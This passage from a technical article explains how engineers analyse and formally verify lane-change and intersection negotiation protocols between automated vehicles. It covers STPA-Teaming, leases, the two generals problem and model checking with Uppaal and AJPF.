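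The influence links improve on analysing vehicles separately because they would connect a wrong braking figure in C with a gap that is too small for A. But the simulation is better evidence that the safeguards work than that the list of faults is complete, and every chain on that list begins with something going wrong inside a vehicle. If A and C interpret the time in C's support message differently, both programs still run as written, so there is no fault to list. Engineers could add "A misinterprets the message" as a basic event, but only if someone has already thought of it.

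### STPA on the lane change

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands instead of parts. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed it for complex systems that rely heavily on software. Leveson explains in the *STPA Handbook* that it covers emergent hazards as well as component failures. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) describes STPA as similar to fault tree analysis, but with a broader set of scenarios.

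Manufacturers can fit STPA into their existing procedures. *Tailoring STPA for SOTIF* reports that an appendix to ISO 21448, the SOTIF standard, mentions STPA as a suitable method, although STPA was not designed for that standard. The analysis has four steps.

Analysts **define the purpose** of the analysis by listing the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. For the lane change, the losses are injury and damage. One hazard is that A and C are too close for C to avoid A. Another is that a car stops or drives very slowly in a motorway lane.

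The analysts **model the control structure** by drawing a diagram of who controls what. A's software commands A's steering and gets feedback from A's sensors, and C's software commands C's brakes and gets feedback from C's sensors. Each controller has a "process model", the information its software currently stores about the situation. A's process model includes that C will hold the gap open until a certain time.

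**Identify unsafe control actions.** Analysts take each command and ask when it would be dangerous. The handbook's definition, quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025), covers any command that leads to a hazard "in a particular context and worst-case environment". There are four ways this can happen, shown here for A's command to enter the lane:

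- A does not give the command, although its own lane is about to end, and comes to a stop in front of other traffic.
- A gives the command although C has not agreed to make room.
- A gives the command too early, before C has slowed down.
- A stops too soon, breaking off the manoeuvre while it straddles both lanes.

**Identify loss scenarios.** For each unsafe action, analysts work out why a controller might take it. A might enter too early because its radar has a fault, which a fault tree would also reveal. It might also do so because its process model is wrong, which could happen if A misread which moment the time in the support message refers to. The remedy is to require the message to state that moment.

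The same steps work for off-board negotiation. *Defining Collaborative Control Interactions Using Systems Theory* (Kopeikin, Leveson and Neogi, 2023) gives the example of a fleet controller that proposes plans for a group of drones to a human operator. The operator's unsafe action is approving a plan too late, when it no longer serves the mission. One possible reason is that the fleet controller updates its plan so often that the operator is always reviewing a new version.

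### Extending STPA to teams

In STPA, an unsafe control action usually has one controller as its subject. But whether that controller's action is safe can depend on what another controller is doing. For example, "C closes the gap" is harmless if A is waiting and dangerous if A is entering. An analyst can include A's action in the context, but STPA does not ensure that the analyst checks every combination. Kopeikin and colleagues conclude that STPA needs more guidance for machines or people that control something together.

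They define nine "collaborative control dynamics", drawn partly from how human teams work. The examples in this table apply them to the road:

| Dynamic | Example on the road |
|---|---|
| Cognitive alignment | A and C have the same information about when the gap will open |
| Lateral coordination | A and C arrange the lane change as equals |
| Mutually closing control loops | A adjusts to C's braking while C adjusts to A's position |
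| Shared authority | C's software and a roadside unit can both set C's speed |
| Transfer of authority | A remote operator takes over A halfway through the manoeuvre |
| Dynamic authority | C may refuse requests on the open road but not near roadworks |
| Dynamic hierarchy | A leads this manoeuvre and C leads the next |
| Dynamic membership | A third car joins the negotiation |
| Dynamic connectivity | A truck moves between A and C and blocks the radio signal |

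Analysts mark the dynamics present in the control structure so they have to consider each one when they look for causes. Kopeikin and colleagues also classify the interactions by seven features. One is whether the controllers were developed together or "meet in field", as cars from rival manufacturers do. Another is whether the controllers exchange messages, only observe each other, or have to predict each other's behaviour without information.

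The researchers applied the scheme to 101 interactions described in aerospace literature, from formation flying to drone swarms. In this sample, systems not yet in service had more complex interactions than those already in use. The researchers caution that the sample does not represent all systems, but it suggests that designers are planning forms of cooperation that safety engineers have little experience with.

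The extended method, STPA-Teaming, appears in full in Kopeikin, *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers*, a doctoral thesis from 2024. It looks for unsafe combinations of control actions, paying particular attention to four problems with authority. In the lane change, they could look like this:

- **Gap:** Neither car checks for a truck behind C, because each car's designers assumed that the other car would do it.
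- **Overlap:** A roadside unit orders C to keep its speed after C has agreed to slow down, a conflict like the one at Überlingen.
- **Transfer:** A remote operator takes control of A without receiving the agreement that A's software has made.
- **Mismatch:** A's software treats C as responsible for keeping the distance once A is in the lane, and C's software treats A as responsible.

### Two constraints from a table of joint actions

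When two cars each have one decision to make, a table is enough to find the unsafe combinations. Car A can enter the lane or wait, and car C can hold the gap open or close it.

| | C holds the gap | C closes the gap |
|---|---|---|
| **A enters** | The lane change succeeds, unless a vehicle close behind C cannot slow down in time | C may hit A, because it gains 5 metres on A every second until it slows |
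| **A waits** | C has slowed for nothing, and so has the traffic behind it | Both drive on as before, unless A's lane ends and A has to stop |

None of the four outcomes is safe in every situation, so analysts have to record the context with each combination. The table also leaves out time. A could enter while C is holding the gap, only for C to close it before A is fully in the lane. Kopeikin and colleagues therefore also go through the orders in which two actions can start and end, of which they list eight. Two are plainly dangerous here. A may start to enter before C starts to hold the gap, or C may stop holding it before A has finished. Each leads to a safety constraint:

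1. A must not start to enter until C is holding the gap and A's own sensors show that it is long enough.
2. Once A has started to enter, C must not close the gap until A is either completely in the new lane or completely back in its old one.

A promise with a time limit can allow C to violate the second constraint. If C promises to hold the gap for four seconds and A is still straddling the lanes when that time runs out, the agreement allows C to speed up, but the constraint does not. The designers could require C to hold the gap until its own sensors show that A is clear. Alternatively, they could forbid A to start unless it is certain to finish in time, but this cannot be guaranteed if something A has not detected could block its way. Using C's sensors seems safer, although it makes C's obligation open-ended.

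The first constraint can cause a deadlock. If C's software slows down only when it detects A starting to move over, A will wait for the gap while C waits for A to move. Model checking, an automatic search through all the states of a model, can find such deadlocks once the rules are precise enough to write down.

### Keeping the number of combinations down

The lane change has unusually few combinations of actions. In the general case that Kopeikin and colleagues describe, each of two controllers can take or not take each of two actions, which gives 16 combinations. Each additional choice of whether to act doubles the number, so *n* controllers with *m* actions each have 2<sup>*nm*</sup> combinations. Ten cars with two actions each have 1,048,576. These counts leave out the order of events and the context.

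Kopeikin's remedy is an algorithm that uses abstraction and automates part of the work. In the lane change, for example, analysts can first ask whether any car enters the lane and whether any car holds a gap for it, rather than what each of the ten cars does. The two questions give four combinations of answers, however many cars there are. Analysts then examine individual cars only in the combinations that could be dangerous.

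A broad category can hide a dangerous case. "Some car enters and some car holds a gap", which sounds like success, includes two cars entering the same gap from opposite sides. Analysts can set a combination aside only if it is safe no matter which car takes which action. If they are unsure, they have to break it down further, which saves them less work.

### Evidence that the extension finds more

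Kopeikin applied STPA-Teaming to a system in which crewed and uncrewed aircraft work together, and found causal factors that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This supports the basic idea, but a second analysis of any system is likely to find something new, and Kopeikin had also developed the method.

Johnson's earlier extension, in *Systems-theoretic safety analyses extended for coordination*, used four types of flawed coordination to analyse the introduction of uncrewed aircraft into military and civil flight operations. It gave more insight into dangerous coordination scenarios than the official hazard analysis did. Bishop's *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System* applied STPA-Teaming to aircraft that have to keep a laser beam pointed at each other, and found that poor coordination, as well as component failures, could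 break the link.

Bishop's work shows that someone other than the inventor can use the method on a system still at an early stage of design. However, all three studies are MIT theses supervised by Leveson, and none concerns road vehicles. A stronger test would be to give the same system to separate teams, some using STPA-Teaming and others using ordinary STPA or fault trees, and compare what they find.

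### The Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge

The KTH team analysed a road system for the 2016 Grand Cooperative Driving Challenge, a competition for university teams. The team entered a small electric research car and a Scania truck. The vehicles had to merge two convoys into one and get through a T-junction, and in a demonstration they had to make way for an emergency vehicle.

Two lead analysts worked with the developers and two safety experts in workshops of four to six people. They started with three types of accident: hitting a vehicle, hitting something else, and subjecting the driver to excessive forces. From these they derived seven hazards, such as too little distance to the vehicle in front. They then defined nine control loops and found 98 unsafe control actions.

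In one of the 98, the software switches on cooperative cruise control without specifying which vehicle to follow. This could happen if the radio link and the car's own sensing fail together, leaving the car with wrong estimates of its surroundings and no messages to correct them. Engineers who counted the radio and the sensors as backups for each other would need to rule out such a simultaneous failure.

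Much of the benefit came before the team had finished its list. Drawing the control structure revealed flaws in the design, so the developers changed the architecture several times. The analysis also helped them settle what the supervisory software was responsible for, which had been partly undefined. When the analysts compared the causes, they noticed that some weaknesses contributed to many unsafe actions. For example, the vehicle needed a way to detect loss of traction. C would need the same ability on a wet road before it declared how hard it could brake.

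The search for causes was the least satisfactory part. The team found it slow and repetitive, and compared it to a brainstorming session that ended when nobody could think of anything else. Its completeness depended on the participants' expertise and imagination, a criticism also made of other methods.

The analysis was also narrow, because the module it covered ended at the router that exchanged messages with other vehicles, and all nine control loops were on KTH's side of it. The analysis could therefore show what KTH's vehicle might do with missing or false data. It was less suited to showing how two correctly working vehicles from different universities might endanger each other, although the team noted that unsafe interactions matter particularly in cooperative driving, where different companies may have designed the vehicles.

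### An automated quarry

The whole group is easier to analyse in a quarry, because one operator runs the site. *A Process to Support Safety Analysis for a System-of-Systems* (Baumgart, Fröberg and Punnekkat) describes a research site where driverless electric haulers carry crushed rock from one crusher to another. A fleet server sends each hauler its missions. People drive the excavator and the wheel loader that fill the haulers, and a site operator supervises. A person with a remote control can take over a single hauler.

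The researchers describe the site at three levels. The broadest covers everything that might be present, including visitors, rescue teams and vehicles the system has no information about, along with conditions such as ice and dust. The middle level covers how machines and people interact, what messages they exchange and which states they can be in. The narrowest covers how a single machine works internally, such as how it carries out an emergency stop.

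They then apply guidewords at each level. "More" can mean more haulers than the site started the day with. "Late" can mean that the system is slow to detect an unauthorised person on the site, or that a hauler's position arrives late. The researchers added "incorrect" for a mission that arrives on time and has the right length but contains wrong positions or speeds. Checking only for lost or delayed messages would miss this error.

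This search revealed many risks the team might otherwise have overlooked, including the takeover of a hauler by remote control. In the design, a remote control requests a connection to a hauler, and the server approves or rejects it. This is a transfer of authority in Kopeikin's sense. If the server and the hauler recorded the change at different times, for instance, the server might keep routing other haulers as though this one were still on its planned track.

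Baumgart and colleagues warn that a safety argument for one site may miss hazards at another. Engineers may also have to revisit the argument for the same site when the operator adds machines, moves a loading point, changes a route or updates software. A quarry operator knows about these changes and can stop work until somebody has checked them. On a motorway, a manufacturer may update C's software overnight without telling the company that made A, and the two cars could negotiate the next morning even though the safety analysis no longer applies.

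### Dependence on the analysts

Analysts searching for causes no longer have to rely on brainstorming alone. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a formal procedure for writing loss scenarios, meant to help newcomers who get stuck and help reviewers spot gaps. A fixed structure can reveal an empty category, but someone still has to know enough about radar, brakes or the other company's software to fill it.

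A talented team doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Quality Control for Real-World STPA* (Thomas and Young, 2026) describes an audit of a government-funded STPA project on a highly consequential information system. The team was very talented, but the project was not meeting its sponsor's expectations. The presentation discusses the use of SAE J3307, a standard for STPA, and the oversight of such projects. If rival car manufacturers used a common standard, each could also review the other's analysis without first learning its private conventions.

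Teams can also benefit from STPA without producing anything an outsider could review. In *STPA Adoption in a Large Defence Organisation*, Poole (2026) reports that BAE Systems Submarines had no formal STPA outputs 18 months after it began to adopt the method, yet Poole calls the effort one of the most valuable things the organisation has done. This fits KTH's experience that drawing the control structure improved the design. But when two manufacturers have to decide whether their cars may negotiate with each other, both need written constraints.

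### No probabilities

STPA doesn't estimate how likely a scenario is. Analysts assume the worst environment and ask whether a command could then lead to a hazard. This prevents them from dismissing a scenario because it seems improbable, but it doesn't show which of the 98 unsafe actions will occur most often. HARA adds a rough ranking through its exposure classes, but these describe how often a situation occurs, not how often the software will make a mistake in it.

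The method of Hussain and colleagues uses probabilities, so it is better at showing whether a safeguard is worth adding. Its results are only as good as the figures engineers put in. Engineers can measure how often radio messages are lost, and manufacturers have failure records for brakes, but they have no comparable figure for how often two companies will interpret a message field differently. If two companies do, the error will occur in every negotiation between their cars that uses that field, until somebody corrects it. Engineers should therefore treat a constraint against such an error as a rule the design must always satisfy, and use probabilities only for events they can count.

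## Checking the negotiation protocol

A negotiation protocol specifies which messages machines send and what each machine does when an answer arrives or doesn't. For the lane change, the hazard analysis produced two constraints. A must not enter before C is holding a long enough gap, and C must not close the gap until A is clear of it. Engineers have to check that the protocol satisfies both constraints no matter which messages the radio link loses or delays.

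### No exchange gives complete certainty

When messages can be lost, acknowledging each one cannot remove all doubt about whether they arrived. Halpern and Moses (1990) explain why in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, using the coordinated attack problem, which they credit to the computer scientist Jim Gray. Two generals camp on separate hilltops above a valley where the enemy waits. They win if both attack at the same time, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture.

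In the two generals problem, two generals must attack together but can communicate only through a messenger who might not get through. The first general proposes an attack at dawn, but he will not attack without an acknowledgement because he can't tell whether the proposal arrived. The second general sends one, but he can't tell whether it arrived either, so he needs an acknowledgement of the acknowledgement. No number of acknowledgements makes it safe for both to attack, even if every message arrives.

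Halpern and Moses prove this by induction on the number of delivered messages. With no messages, the second general has no information about the plan, so a joint attack is impossible. Suppose that *k* messages are not enough but *k* + 1 are. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals must always attack together, the other has to attack even if that message gets lost. The last message therefore makes no difference, and *k* messages would have been enough, which contradicts the assumption.

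The generals lack common knowledge of the plan, which would require that both know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. Each delivered message adds at most one level. *Common knowledge revisited* gives the general result that when communication is not guaranteed, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would have done so without any communication.

The theory also applies to machines if we say that a machine "knows" a fact when the fact holds in every situation consistent with the machine's own record of events. When C's support message reaches A, A knows that C has agreed, but C does not know that A knows. C learns this when A's confirmation arrives, but A does not know whether it arrived.

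Repeating a message makes it more likely to get through. In *When Cooperation Should End*, a car repeats its request every 100 milliseconds for up to a second, which allows about ten attempts. If the radio lost one message in ten, independently each time, all ten would fail once in 10 billion negotiations. But a truck between the two cars could block all ten, so engineers cannot rely on that figure.

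### Making every partial outcome safe

The generals' problem has no solution because either general loses by attacking alone. The lane change is more forgiving. If C holds the gap and A stays out, C only loses some time. The dangerous mismatch is A entering while C is not holding the gap. A protocol can rule this out by making C commit first:

1. A sends its declaration.
2. C opens the gap, records its promise to hold it and sends the support message.
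3. A checks the gap with its own sensors, sends its confirmation and enters.

The table shows what happens if the radio loses any one of these messages.

| Lost message | Car A | Car C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Waits, then gives up | Drives on at 30 m/s | No lane change |
| Support | Waits, then gives up | Holds the gap until its promise ends | C has slowed for nothing |
| Confirmation that A will start | Enters the lane | Holds the gap as promised | The lane change succeeds |
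| Confirmation that A will not start | Stays in its lane | Holds the gap until its promise ends | C loses a few seconds |

The third row is safe only if C does not treat silence as a refusal. If C's software closed the gap whenever no confirmation arrived, a single lost message could put A in front of an accelerating car. The confirmation lets C stop waiting early if A has changed its plan, but safety must not depend on C receiving it.

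In *When Cooperation Should End*, C instead starts to slow down only after it receives the confirmation. If every confirmation gets lost, the gap never opens, and A stays out because it may enter only once the gap is large enough. This is also safe, but it relies entirely on A's measurement of the gap.

For some agreements, any mismatch between the vehicles is dangerous. If two cars side by side agree to swap lanes at the same moment and only one moves, it will hit the other. Designers have to split such a manoeuvre into steps, for example by having one car drop back first. *Cooperation with Disagreement Correction* (2014) gives the example of a platoon in which one vehicle's weak brakes limit how hard all the others may accelerate. If a message with a new limit gets lost, the vehicles apply different limits. They could fall back to the strictest limit whenever an update is overdue, but they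 would still disagree briefly before doing so.

### Putting a time limit on the promise

A lease is a promise that expires at a stated time unless renewed. Cary Gray and David Cheriton (1989) introduced the idea in *Leases* for computers that keep copies of files from a shared server. While a computer holds a lease on a file, it can use its copy without asking the server, and the server blocks any change to the file that the computer hasn't approved. If the computer crashes or loses its connection, the server only has to wait for the lease to run out, so these failures can delay changes but do not produce wrong results.

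Suppose C's support message grants A the gap for 6 seconds from a time written in the message. The lane change takes 4 seconds, and the two cars' clocks differ by up to 0.1 seconds. If A's clock is behind C's, C's 6 seconds will be over when A's clock shows only 5.9. The latest time at which A can start, measured from the grant, is therefore

6 − 4 − 0.1 = 1.9 seconds.

After that, A has to give up and ask again. If the message takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, A has 1.6 seconds left in which to check the gap and start. Gray and Cheriton give the equivalent formula for files:

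*t*<sub>c</sub> = max(0, *t*<sub>s</sub> − (*m*<sub>prop</sub> + 2*m*<sub>proc</sub>) − *ε*)

Here *t*<sub>s</sub> is the length of the lease at the server and *t*<sub>c</sub> is the part the receiving computer can use. The subtracted terms are the message's travel time, its processing time at both ends and an allowance *ε* for clock differences. For the lane change, the usable time is 6 − 0.3 − 0.1 = 5.6 seconds, and A needs 4 seconds to complete the manoeuvre.

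The formula also shows that a lease can be too short to be worth granting. If C held the gap for only 4 seconds, A could never start in time, but C would still slow down. Gray and Cheriton make the same point about files, where a very short lease is worse than none because it delays changes to a file without helping its readers.

Without an expiry time, the designers have two options, both bad. If C holds the gap until A reports that it has finished, and A's radio fails, C will keep driving slowly behind an empty gap indefinitely. If C instead stops holding the gap after 6 seconds, but the support message doesn't include this limit, A could start the manoeuvre after 5 seconds and be a quarter of the way through when C speeds up.

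The lease limits only when A may start. If the manoeuvre takes longer than planned, the second constraint still forbids C from closing the gap.

*T-Lease* (2021) formally states the safety property of a lease. Whenever the holder has an unexpired lease, the granter must have a record of granting it to that holder. The granter may also have a record of a lease that the holder does not have, which is why a lost message is harmless.

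### Searching every state with timed automata

When two cars exchange three messages, an engineer can check by hand what happens if each message is lost. Retries, cancellations and a third car produce too many cases to check by hand, so engineers use a model checker to search them. If it finds a state that violates a stated property, it can print the sequence of events that led to that state.

For protocols with time limits, the model is often a set of timed automata. A timed automaton has a finite number of locations, such as "waiting" and "entering", and one or more clocks. A transition between locations can reset a clock to zero, and it can have a guard, which is a condition on the clocks that must be true before the automaton can take the transition. A location can have an invariant, which limits how long the automaton may stay there.

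A simple model of the lane change could look like this:

- **Car A** moves from "driving" to "waiting" when it sends its declaration. It moves from "waiting" to "entering" only if a support message has arrived and no more than 1.9 seconds have passed since the grant. Otherwise, it returns to "driving". It leaves "entering" after 4 seconds.
- **Car C** moves from "driving" to "opening" when the declaration arrives, then to "holding" when it grants the gap and resets its clock. After 6 seconds it moves to "closing".
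- **The radio** may deliver each message, delay it or lose it.

All clocks in a timed automaton run at the same rate, so the modeller represents the difference between the cars' clocks as an unknown offset of up to 0.1 seconds. Clocks can take infinitely many values, so the tool groups values that allow the same behaviour and searches the groups.

Suppose the designers forgot the clock allowance and let A start up to 2 seconds after the grant. The tool would find a run in which A's clock is 0.1 seconds behind C's and A starts when its own clock shows 1.95 seconds. C's clock then shows 2.05, so A finishes at 6.05 on C's clock, 0.05 seconds after C may start closing. Such a short overlap would rarely cause a crash, but it shows that the time limits are inconsistent.

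### Safety and progress

Engineers have to state what they want the tool to check. A safety property requires that something bad never happens. For two cars at a crossing, it could be "never both in the zone". In the notation of Uppaal, a widely used model checker for timed automata, with symbols in place of keyboard characters, this is

A□ ¬(car1.in ∧ car2.in).

The "A" means "on all paths" and has nothing to do with car A, and the box means "always". A progress property, which computer scientists call liveness, requires that something good eventually happens. "Someone eventually goes" could be

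(car1.waiting ∧ car2.waiting) ⇝ (car1.in ∨ car2.in),

where the arrow means "leads to". Whenever both cars are waiting, at least one of them must eventually enter.

A protocol that never lets two cars into the zone at once can still deadlock, so that neither car ever goes. A safety proof alone therefore doesn't show that the protocol works.

A deadlock check only establishes that some step is always possible, so it would miss a livelock. Engineers therefore need to check a separate property for the progress they want.

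If the radio may lose every message, no protocol can guarantee that A will change lanes. A protocol can still guarantee that A will either enter or give up, and that C will eventually be free to speed up again. Proving a stronger progress property requires an assumption about the radio. For example, *T-Lease* assumes an upper limit on message delay in its analysis.

Savic, Schiller and Papatriantafilou (2017), in *Distributed Algorithm for Collision Avoidance at Road Intersections*, designed a protocol for cars that negotiate a crossing among themselves and may face an unknown number of communication failures. They found that the protocol satisfies both safety and progress "in all realistic situations". Using real data, they also found that failures increased the crossing delay only slightly, even when highly correlated. Correlated failures are the more relevant test because whatever blocks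 one message is likely to block the next.

### Verifying a platoon's decisions and timing

The lane change model takes only a few lines to describe, but the software in a real vehicle is much larger. *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) deals with this size by checking the decisions of a single vehicle separately from the timing of the whole platoon.

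In this platoon, a professional driver leads and the other vehicles follow automatically. A vehicle that wants to join in front of vehicle X sends a request to the leader, which orders X to increase its gap from about 5 metres to about 17. Once the leader receives confirmation that the gap is open, it sends an agreement to the joining vehicle, whose driver then changes lanes by hand. The joining vehicle's speed control becomes automatic, and so does its steering when it is less than 20 metres from the vehicle in front. Finally, it reports to the leader, which tells X to reduce its gap again.

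Each vehicle has a decision program written in Gwendolen, a programming language in which the programmer writes out the vehicle's goals, its stored information and its plans. Kamali and colleagues checked this program with AJPF, an extension of a model checker for Java programs. AJPF examines the program itself, so nobody has to build a separate model of its decisions. It went through every combination of messages and sensor reports that the program might receive. The properties included:

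- A vehicle that has not received the leader's agreement never starts to change lanes.
- A vehicle that has asked to join, receives the agreement and is not yet in the right lane eventually starts to change lanes.
- The speed control never becomes automatic before the vehicle has changed lanes.
- The steering never becomes automatic before the vehicle is close enough to the one in front.
- A vehicle that wants to leave never switches off automatic control without the leader's agreement.

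The second is a progress property and the others are safety properties. Checking one vehicle's program took around 12 hours, and checking the whole platoon this way was infeasible. AJPF also could not handle time limits.

The timing model, built by hand in Uppaal, has a leader and three other vehicles. Each of the three has one automaton for its physical actions and another for its communication, but the model leaves out the reasoning behind their decisions. Uppaal checked the properties in less than 3 seconds. It confirmed that a vehicle gets the agreement only after X has made room, and that X always makes room after a request. It also confirmed that joining takes 50 to 90 seconds and leaving takes 30 to 50 seconds.

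To combine the two sets of results, Kamali and colleagues used over-approximation, which means replacing a component with a simpler one that can do everything the original can and possibly more. For example, in the AJPF check they replaced "the message arrives within 3 seconds" with "the message eventually arrives". If the program behaves correctly with the looser version, it also behaves correctly with the real one. They proved that the results hold for the combined system, provided the decision program has no time limits of its own and each property concerns either decisions or timing.

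The simplifications matter most for lost messages. In the Uppaal model, sending and receiving are a single step, so messages cannot be lost, and the leader handles only one request at a time. If the joining vehicle doesn't report in time, the leader orders X to close the gap. This makes sense if the vehicle never changed lanes. But if it did and its report was lost, the leader would order X to close a gap with a vehicle in it. X's own distance control would then have to prevent a collision, and the researchers left verifying such controls to other methods.

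### Adding space to the model

The 2016 study assumed that the lane change itself was safe. In *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time*, Kamali, Linker and Fisher (2018) added a controller for this step. The controller uses two kinds of road space, called reservations and claims. A reservation covers the vehicle and the distance it needs to stop. A claim works like a turn signal and marks the space the vehicle would occupy after changing lanes.

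A vehicle that wants to change lanes first places a claim in the new lane. If the claim overlaps with another vehicle's claim or reservation, the vehicle waits for a limited time and then gives up. Otherwise, it turns the claim into a reservation and keeps its reservation in the old lane, so it occupies both lanes until it has finished changing lanes. The second lane-change constraint treats a car straddling two lanes in much the same way.

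The researchers didn't have to repeat the 12-hour check, because the new controller exchanges the same messages with the decision program in the same order. They ran Uppaal again with a leader and four other vehicles. The new model had no deadlocks, and joining and leaving stayed within the earlier time bounds. A vehicle that still detected a possible collision at the end of its waiting time always gave up. They also checked that joining and leaving remained possible, meaning that at least one sequence of events leads to success, but this does not guarantee that a vehicle that asks to join will eventually get in.

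They reused an earlier proof of the central safety property, that no two vehicles' reservations ever overlap. The proof comes from Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and unlike the Uppaal results, it is not limited to a particular platoon size. Its two main assumptions are that all vehicles keep their distance from those in front and behind, and that they all follow the same rule for changing lanes. A human driver who cuts in without checking would violate the second assumption, so the proof does not cover mixed traffic.

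### A protocol that tolerates any delay or loss

*Safe Cooperation of Automated Vehicles* (Heß, Löper and Hesse, German Aerospace Center, 2017) presents a protocol for lane changes. According to the abstract, a formal analysis showed that the protocol is correct even if messages are arbitrarily delayed or lost. The protocol does require that nobody can alter or fake messages.

The protocol has only two types of message. A sends a Request, which describes the space it wants to use and from when. C may ignore it or answer with a Promise. A separate safety program in each car, the supervisor, controls the Promises:

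1. The supervisor always has an emergency manoeuvre ready that would bring its car to a safe stop.
2. When C's driving software wants to send a Promise, C's supervisor checks whether its emergency manoeuvre would cross the requested space. If so, it blocks the Promise.
3. If not, the supervisor records the Promise and only then lets the message out. From that moment, every new emergency manoeuvre for C has to avoid the space.
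4. If the Promise reaches A, A's supervisor may use that space when it plans its own emergency manoeuvre.

C records each Promise before sending it, so if A has received a Promise, C must already have recorded it. If a Promise is lost or late, C keeps space free that A is not using, which is the harmless mismatch. A doesn't need to confirm anything, because C's duty begins before it sends the message. A's Requests need no safety check, since a Request alone changes nothing.

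The protocol limits promises by position as well as time. C only has to stay out of the parts of the reserved space that A can still reach, given A's latest position and speed. If A drops far back, C can use the space again without any message. C therefore depends less on A's clock, but it must be able to observe A.

To keep the check quick, Heß and colleagues have the supervisor test only the current emergency manoeuvre, rather than search for another that would make a Promise possible. As a result, C will sometimes refuse when it could have helped. C may also ignore every Request, so the protocol guarantees safety but not progress.

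The design covers agreements between two vehicles at a time, and the researchers tested a prototype in simulation. Their calculations for normal driving covered speeds from 10 to 20 m/s. Cars A and C travel at 25 and 30 m/s, which would require new calculations of how the cars move, but the argument about messages does not depend on speed.

### Negotiating with an intersection controller

In off-board negotiation, the controller can take C's role and commit first. Booking space at a crossing is a well-established idea. *LIDSA* (2026) traces it to a scheme by Dresner and Stone, in which a central system grants each vehicle a slot in space and time, originally in order of arrival.

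Farina and colleagues used a version of this for their miniature cars. Each car proposes a speed profile and revises it until it fits the controller's bookings. The crossing has four square conflict zones, each 0.9 metres wide, and only one car may occupy a zone at a time. The controller checks each proposal in three stages. Before the crossing, the car must keep a safe distance from the one ahead. Inside it, the car's times in each zone must not overlap existing bookings. Beyond the crossing, its speed and distance must be compatible with those of the car that left before it.

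The negotiation ends because only one car negotiates at a time. There are finitely many other bookings, and they stay the same during the negotiation, so a car that keeps being pushed later eventually reaches a time when all the zones are free. The rule that the controller can only push a car later would not guarantee this on its own, since the controller could keep postponing the car forever. The system switches to its backup mode if the car would have to drive too slowly to arrive that late, or if it leaves the 2-metre negotiation zone without a slot. At the top speed of 1 m/s, a car has only 2 seconds for the whole exchange.

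The controller never explicitly accepts or rejects a proposal. It sends back the permitted times, and the car infers that it has a booking if its profile fits them. A lost reply is fairly harmless, because the controller has only recorded a booking that the car doesn't use. It is dangerous for the car to infer a booking that the controller hasn't recorded, and rounding could cause this. Suppose the earliest permitted entry is 4.00 seconds from now and the car's profile has it entering at 3.996. This is too early, so the controller records nothing. If the car's software rounds 3.996 to 4.00, the car drives on without a booking, and the controller may give the zone to another car. An explicit acceptance with a booking number would prevent this.

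The backup mode brings back the generals' problem. In the original design, booking stops and the cars follow ordinary right-of-way rules. But a car that misses the notice will still follow its booking, while another car may enter because it has right of way. In the demonstration, all the cars stopped instead. This is simpler, but a car that misses the order to stop could still hit one that has stopped in a conflict zone. Designers could treat bookings as leases that the controller must keep renewing until the car reaches its last safe stopping point. A car that receives no renewal would then stop without needing a notice.

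Stopping everyone also sacrifices progress. A single car with a flat battery can trigger the backup mode, and then nobody goes until someone intervenes.

### Checking a protocol from 2026

*When Cooperation Should End* describes a road protocol in enough detail for someone to turn it into timed automata. It specifies both cars' states, the messages they send in each state and the time limits. Negotiation may take up to 1 second and the whole manoeuvre up to 8 seconds. The researchers evaluated the protocol in traffic simulations and did not use a model checker.

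A model checker would soon find a case in which the two cars disagree. Suppose C's acceptance reaches A after 0.95 seconds. A starts the manoeuvre and sends its confirmation by radio, but C never receives it. At 1 second, C's time limit for the negotiation expires and C returns to normal driving, while A continues the manoeuvre they agreed on.

The protocol limits how long the disagreement can last. A keeps sending confirmations every 100 milliseconds, and C must respond within 100 milliseconds to any it receives. C's response will be an ordinary message about its own plans, which ends the manoeuvre on A's side. The disagreement lasts a few tenths of a second if the radio is working, but if the radio is blocked, it could last until A's own time limit, about 7 seconds later. Throughout that time, only A's check of the gap keeps A from entering unsafely.

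The protocol's main innovation is a message that lets A cancel the manoeuvre, so that C stops making room. In the simulations, this halved the average time cars spent in unsuccessful manoeuvres, so it helps with progress. It also adds a safety property to check, that A can never cancel while it is partly in C's lane. In the simulations, A cancelled when it no longer had a reason to change lanes, and traffic ahead could remove that reason halfway through the manoeuvre. The designers would have to rule out cancellation once A starts to enter C's lane.

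### When the code differs from the model

A proof about a model doesn't automatically hold for the code that runs in a car. Kamali and colleagues partly closed this gap by running AJPF on the decision program itself, which controlled their simulated vehicles and was intended for a real one. Their timing results still depend on automata they built by hand. To connect the automata to the program, they described how the automata behave, leaving out time, and checked that the program behaves the same way. They hoped to generate the automata from the program in future, which would prevent copying mistakes.

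The paper's description of its model does not quite match its results. It gives 10 ± 5 seconds for adjusting a gap or closing up to the vehicle in front, and 20 ± 5 seconds for changing lanes. A vehicle that joins in the middle needs two gap adjustments, one approach and one lane change, so the fastest possible join should take 30 seconds. But the property that Uppaal confirmed has a minimum of 50 seconds. The model presumably used different values from those in the text. This probably doesn't affect the other properties, but it shows how easily a model can end up differing from its description.

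The decision program also lacked two procedures that a real platoon would need. One keeps the platoon safe during a temporary communication delay, and the other dissolves it if the delay persists. When the researchers added them, AJPF could no longer verify any property. A manufacturer that included them for use on the road would therefore be running an unverified program.

The lane change could go wrong in similar ways. The model counts A's 1.9 seconds from the time written in the support message, but a programmer might count them from when the message arrives. A fully loaded car might need 5 seconds to change lanes instead of 4. Or C's computer might restart and lose its record of the promise. For file servers, Gray and Cheriton propose that the server remember the longest lease it has granted and wait that long after a restart. C could hold its gap for 6 seconds after restarting, if it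 still has enough information to do so.

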